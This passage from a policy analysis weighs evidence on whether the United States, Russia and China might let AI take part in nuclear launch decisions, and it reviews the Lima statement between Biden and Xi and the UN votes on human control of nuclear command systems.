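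Another author whom Su and Yuan quote wants the nuclear powers to ban AI from their nuclear command systems and to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles that use AI. The rule on uncrewed vehicles would probably outlaw Russia's Poseidon. The ban on AI in command systems is much stricter than American policy. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" but would keep a person in the loop for nuclear use.

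Su and Yuan conclude that there "seems a general consensus" among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist and that humans should make the final decision. This is useful evidence about the people who publish, but weaker evidence about the people who build the systems, since an officer working on a secret dead hand would be unlikely to describe it in a journal.

Saalman's survey also covers equipment. A large state missile company began work in 2015 on using deep learning to combine data from several radars, and the PLA has bought software for detecting cyberattacks. Researchers from the PLA's former Strategic Support Force tested an experimental military AI on two commercial chatbots to teach it about "unpredictable human enemies". All of this is for detection, assessment or decision support. The survey's summary also says that China "has integrated" precision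 guidance into its DF-26 missile, but the body says only that AI "would" improve the missile's aim. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that China has already put AI in the missile.

### The case for alarm

China rejected limits on AI in nuclear weapons at talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Washington Times (2024), this raised American concerns that Beijing might be considering a system that would fire automatically if an attack killed the regime's leaders.

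The article didn't say who had these concerns, and its only evidence for such a system was the refusal. It also said that Perimeter can launch missiles automatically, leaving out the officer in the bunker. According to its opening sentence, General Cotton said that China and Russia "may not" prohibit AI from authorising nuclear use, but the article quoted him saying something milder, that he hoped both countries understood the need for people in the loop.

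A government can refuse to discuss its nuclear command for other reasons. The article itself reports that Chinese officials believed even talking about such systems would undermine deterrence. A weaker side also has more to gain from secrecy, and China has about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, according to *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025). Six months after Geneva, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

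Several facts about China together make a much better case for alarm. Johnson thinks China could have both motives for automation that Horowitz and colleagues describe: fear of a coup and doubt about its second strike. In an earlier article, *Impact Of AI On Nuclear Deterrence*, Saalman argues that China and Russia worry their sensors would miss a fast, stealthy American attack, so a machine that detects and responds sooner strongly appeals to them.

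If China's leaders also refuse to delegate launch authority to their generals, they face the problem that a dead hand is meant to solve, which is how to guarantee retaliation without trusting anyone else with the weapons in peacetime. This argument is plausible, and it doesn't assume that Chinese leaders are reckless.

But Johnson presents this as an argument about what might tempt Beijing. He also reports general agreement among nuclear-armed states that they should not hand such decisions to machines. From what is known, China has responded to its fears by making retaliation more certain while leaving the decision with people. Its stockpile has more than doubled from about 250 warheads, and it has mobile command posts. A March 2025 article from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies predicted that China would answer American military AI in the same way, with missiles that are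 more mobile and better at getting through defences.

The Pacific Research Institute's article quotes Richard Fisher, an American analyst of the Chinese military, as saying that Beijing wants nuclear superiority. Even if he is right, a larger arsenal would make a dead hand less necessary. The same article quotes Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, as saying that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that nobody wants AI-controlled nuclear weapons.

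### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is when people assume that a foreign government reasons the way their own does. In this debate, it can make Americans too relaxed about their rivals or too frightened of them.

Americans would be complacent to assume that Moscow and Beijing share their caution. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that nuclear powers mean different things by deterrence. In her account, Russian deterrence relies more on coercion, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation than Western theory does. Software built on one side's assumptions could therefore misread the other side's signals even when it works as designed. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions.

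The Russian evidence supports her in one area. The designers of Russia's warning systems trusted the algorithm more than the operator, which would surprise an American who had learned the opposite from Petrov's story. On the launch decision, however, Russian officers say much the same as American ones, that a person should give the order.

Chinese strategists also differ over what "strategic stability" means. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes one influential school that treats nuclear weapons as only one factor among many in stable relations between states. Another uses the term much as American arms controllers first did, to mean that neither side has much reason to attack or to build more weapons. An American negotiator can't be sure which meaning a Chinese counterpart intends. That could make talks about AI harder, but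 it doesn't show that either school would let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

The opposite mistake is to read American ideas and fears into foreign texts. Saalman notes that Chinese academic writing on AI and nuclear weapons draws on Western work, especially American work. For example, Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts who list what AI could do for nuclear forces, from better command networks to delivery systems that operate "more autonomously". Su and Yuan say the analysts were following a 2019 article by James Johnson. Johnson was at an institute in California when he argued that China might automate. An American official who came across the list in a paper on Chinese thinking could easily mistake it for a PLA plan.

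Yuan's 2026 paper has a similar problem. Its section on Chinese perspectives lists the same three risk factors, including the degree of human control, that CNAS had set out a year earlier. A footnote cites both CNAS and a *PLA Daily* article, but a reader who skipped the footnote would think the framework was Chinese.

This criticism weakens the case about China more than the case about Russia, because the Chinese case relies much more on translated articles. Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, so nobody can dismiss it as an echo of American writing, although the idea that it fires by itself may owe something to *Dr. Strangelove*. The Chinese articles still have some value as evidence. Saalman warns that borrowed ideas can steer Chinese research, whether researchers want to copy an American system or defeat it.

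Chinese analysts may misread Americans too. According to Richter, they see American decisions to put AI into parts of nuclear command as a threat to China's second strike. American commanders describe the same work as helping human decision-makers.

Those who favour the more alarmed interpretation can reply that Chinese secrecy is a reason for caution. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in secret, so a lack of evidence for a Chinese version proves little. Su and Yuan note that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command focuses on China's competitors, so outsiders learn little from it about China itself. Richter, who thinks the Chinese debate is worth following, concedes that this opacity limits how well anyone can predict Beijing's plans.

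This is a good reason to keep watching and to ask Beijing questions, but not to think that China is more likely than the United States to automate a launch, because secrecy hides restraint as well as recklessness. Mennesson and Harjani find that recent AI policies in both countries do not address nuclear command, and they can't tell whether the omission reflects inattention or deliberate ambiguity. The United States publishes far more on AI and nuclear weapons than China does, so a Chinese analyst who only counted documents might conclude that Washington was more eager to automate.

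Assuming the worst could also encourage automation in both countries. Yuan writes that the major nuclear powers are pursuing AI for nuclear command on the assumption that the others are doing the same. If Americans believe China has a dead hand, that could help justify more automation in the United States, which Chinese analysts would then cite as a reason for China to automate too.

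## What the three governments have promised, and how they voted

The United States and China have both promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, though the American promise covers more of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than the Chinese one. Russia has made no comparable promise. But the United States and Russia both voted against a 2025 United Nations resolution that demanded human control, and China didn't support it either.

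### The American promise

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This covers the warning and advice before the decision and the orders after it, as well as the decision itself. But the government decides which actions are "critical". American satellites and radars already raise alarms automatically, so officials evidently don't think that step needs a person. The promise would probably also permit software that ranked the president's options, as long as people checked the alarm and gave the order.

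In October 2024 the administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, along with a framework that forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from the loop for the same critical actions. This appears to rule out the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but a later president could withdraw the rule because it is an executive instruction.

In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal money for using an autonomous system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for a launch. Congress did not pass the bill.

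The defence act for fiscal 2025, which did become law, contains a milder statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the forces carry out a president's decision. An automatic launcher would be hard to reconcile with that principle, but no funding ban backs the statement. It also barely addresses software that advises the president before the decision.

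Donald Trump's administration has repeated the promise. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement to the UN on behalf of the American, British and French governments, restates their commitment to "human control and involvement" in all the critical actions. Three days later, the American delegate referred other governments to that statement, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The joint statement omits the phrase "in the loop", but so did the three governments' joint pledge in 2022, so the omission is probably not a retreat.

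### From Geneva to Lima

In December 2021, Chinese diplomats submitted a paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference. They urged governments to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control and to make sure people could stop them at any time. "Relevant weapon systems" could include nuclear weapons, but the phrase does not commit China to including them.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western promise that only humans would decide on nuclear use. Neither did so at the time. On 16 November, Biden met Xi in Lima. According to the White House, both men agreed on keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same commitment in nearly the same words.

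Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said at a White House briefing that the two countries had never said this together before. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

A reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position, since it had recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan said only that the leaders had not reached such an agreement at their previous summit and now they had. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Xi changed a policy or just agreed to state an existing one. The second seems more likely, because there is little evidence that China ever planned to automate a launch.

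The Lima statement covers only the decision. Under its wording, a program could assess an alarm, recommend retaliation and transmit the order, as long as a person decided whether to retaliate. It may also allow some kinds of dead hand, since a leader could choose the response to an attack years in advance, leave a machine to carry it out, and say that a human had made the decision. The American wording is harder to evade because it also covers the actions that carry out the decision.

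The statement is also not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. Asked whether Trump would honour it, Sullivan said he had no assurances. The joint statement at the UN a year later suggests that the American commitment survived, although it mentions neither Lima nor China.

In November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that covers AI. Its language on human control again refers to "relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones, so it does not confirm the nuclear commitment. This might be a step back from Lima, but more probably the drafters reused the 2021 language because they were writing about military AI in general.

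Neither the United States nor China has explained in detail what it means by human control, and officials could hardly check compliance with the Lima statement without first agreeing on a definition. People outside government have done some of the work of defining terms. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and its participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, but they can't make commitments for either government.

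### The other nuclear powers

The United States, Britain and France made their joint pledge in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the NPT, three months before the American posture review appeared. They presented it as responsible practice for all nuclear-weapon states, which made it an implicit challenge to Russia and China. Russia did not adopt the pledge. The conference ended without an agreed document because Russia objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

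All five NPT nuclear states, the P5, can still agree on general principles. In January 2022, weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, they jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but they did not mention AI. In their October 2025 statement, the three Western governments said they wanted the next NPT conference to succeed, but it too failed, in 2026.

The European Leadership Network's 2023 comparison of the P5, by Saltini, drew on studies of each country, including the Russian and Chinese papers discussed earlier. It found that all five governments reject full automation of nuclear command, but left more doubt about whether they mean the same thing by human control. One government might mean that a person has to start every launch, and another that a person can stop one.

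The comparison relies on official statements and on specialists who read the open literature, so it is better evidence of what governments are willing to say than of what they have built. But if Russia's leaders were eager to automate the launch decision, we might expect Russian specialists to be preparing the case for it, and few of them are.

### The demand for human control

The widest demand for human control is in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23. Mexico led the drafting and began consulting other governments in July 2025. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December.

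The resolution's first operative paragraph "demands" that, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons, people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. This covers all of NC3, from early warning to the transmission of orders. The second urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry out those policies. The third calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures. The fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026.

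The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands", and it creates no new body. It also does not define "human control". Switzerland voted for it but complained that it does not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan, the remaining nuclear-armed states, abstained.

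The American, British and French governments said they voted no because the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. In the next sentence, they repeated their commitment to human control. The resolution mentions one benefit, that AI could help verify disarmament, but none for early warning or command, where all three governments might want to use AI.

This can't be the whole explanation, because other governments made the same criticism and voted differently. Australia wanted more on the opportunities and voted yes. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities and abstained. The three Western powers presumably disliked something else as well. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) suggests that these three and Russia wanted to prevent even a non-binding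 text from creating expectations about how they should behave. This is an inference, but it is plausible because the resolution asks nuclear-weapon states to publish their rules and report on them, and governments rarely welcome such requests about the most secret part of their armed forces.

Russia explained its position more fully the day before the committee vote, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that governments should discuss nuclear AI as part of strategic stability as a whole, mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He called the resolution premature because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Until they do, he said, any commitments would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

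Russia's delegate had a point about definitions. The European Leadership Network had raised much the same doubt two years earlier, and India gave a similar reason for abstaining. But India still said that humans would take its decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia's delegate gave no such assurance, though he apparently had nothing to lose by doing so, especially as the commander of Russia's missile forces says that people operate the system for sending battle orders. This omission is the strongest support in the diplomatic record for the view that Russia differs from the other major nuclear powers. However, it is only an omission, and Russian diplomats may have been unwilling to accept a standard that Western governments had written.

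China also explained its vote, and Mennesson and Harjani describe its reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Its abstention is at least consistent with the Lima statement, which the resolution's preamble quotes approvingly while urging other governments to make similar declarations. Neither China nor the United States asked for a separate vote on the quotation, though the United States voted against the whole text.

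### Reading a "no"

The nine votes against do not show that those countries support automation. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic have no nuclear weapons, and three of the other six promised human control while explaining their opposition.

Governments also vote against UN texts, or abstain on them, for reasons that have little to do with the main subject. At the same session, the United States abstained on Japan's annual resolution about a world without nuclear weapons. The US delegate cited differences over several paragraphs, including the language on gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, but said Washington supported the text's central step-by-step approach to disarmament.

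No government had to vote on human control separately from the rest of the AI resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on only two of the resolution's paragraphs. The first, in the preamble, warns that AI can malfunction, hallucinate or suffer intrusion, with possibly catastrophic results. The Assembly kept it by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. Switzerland abstained on that paragraph in committee because it thought the wording confused ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI, and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The second paragraph, which returned the subject to the agenda in 2026, passed by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The governments that requested these votes could also have requested one on the demand for human control,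 but did not.

The votes do give some evidence of each government's attitude to international rules, on which the United States has moved closer to Russia. A second resolution at the same session dealt with military AI in general and provided for talks in Geneva. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. In 2025 it voted no, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, and warned of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology. China did not oppose that resolution or abstain on it. On a third text, about autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia again voted no and China abstained.

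These votes are a poor measure of willingness to automate. They would rank the United States alongside Russia and make China the more cautious power, but the American objection is to letting the UN set the rules, and Washington has promised more about human control than Beijing has. American officials make the same kind of inference when they cite China's refusal to talk in Geneva as a sign of its intentions.

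At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their arsenals under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine of those countries, including the United States, Russia and China, boycotted the conference.
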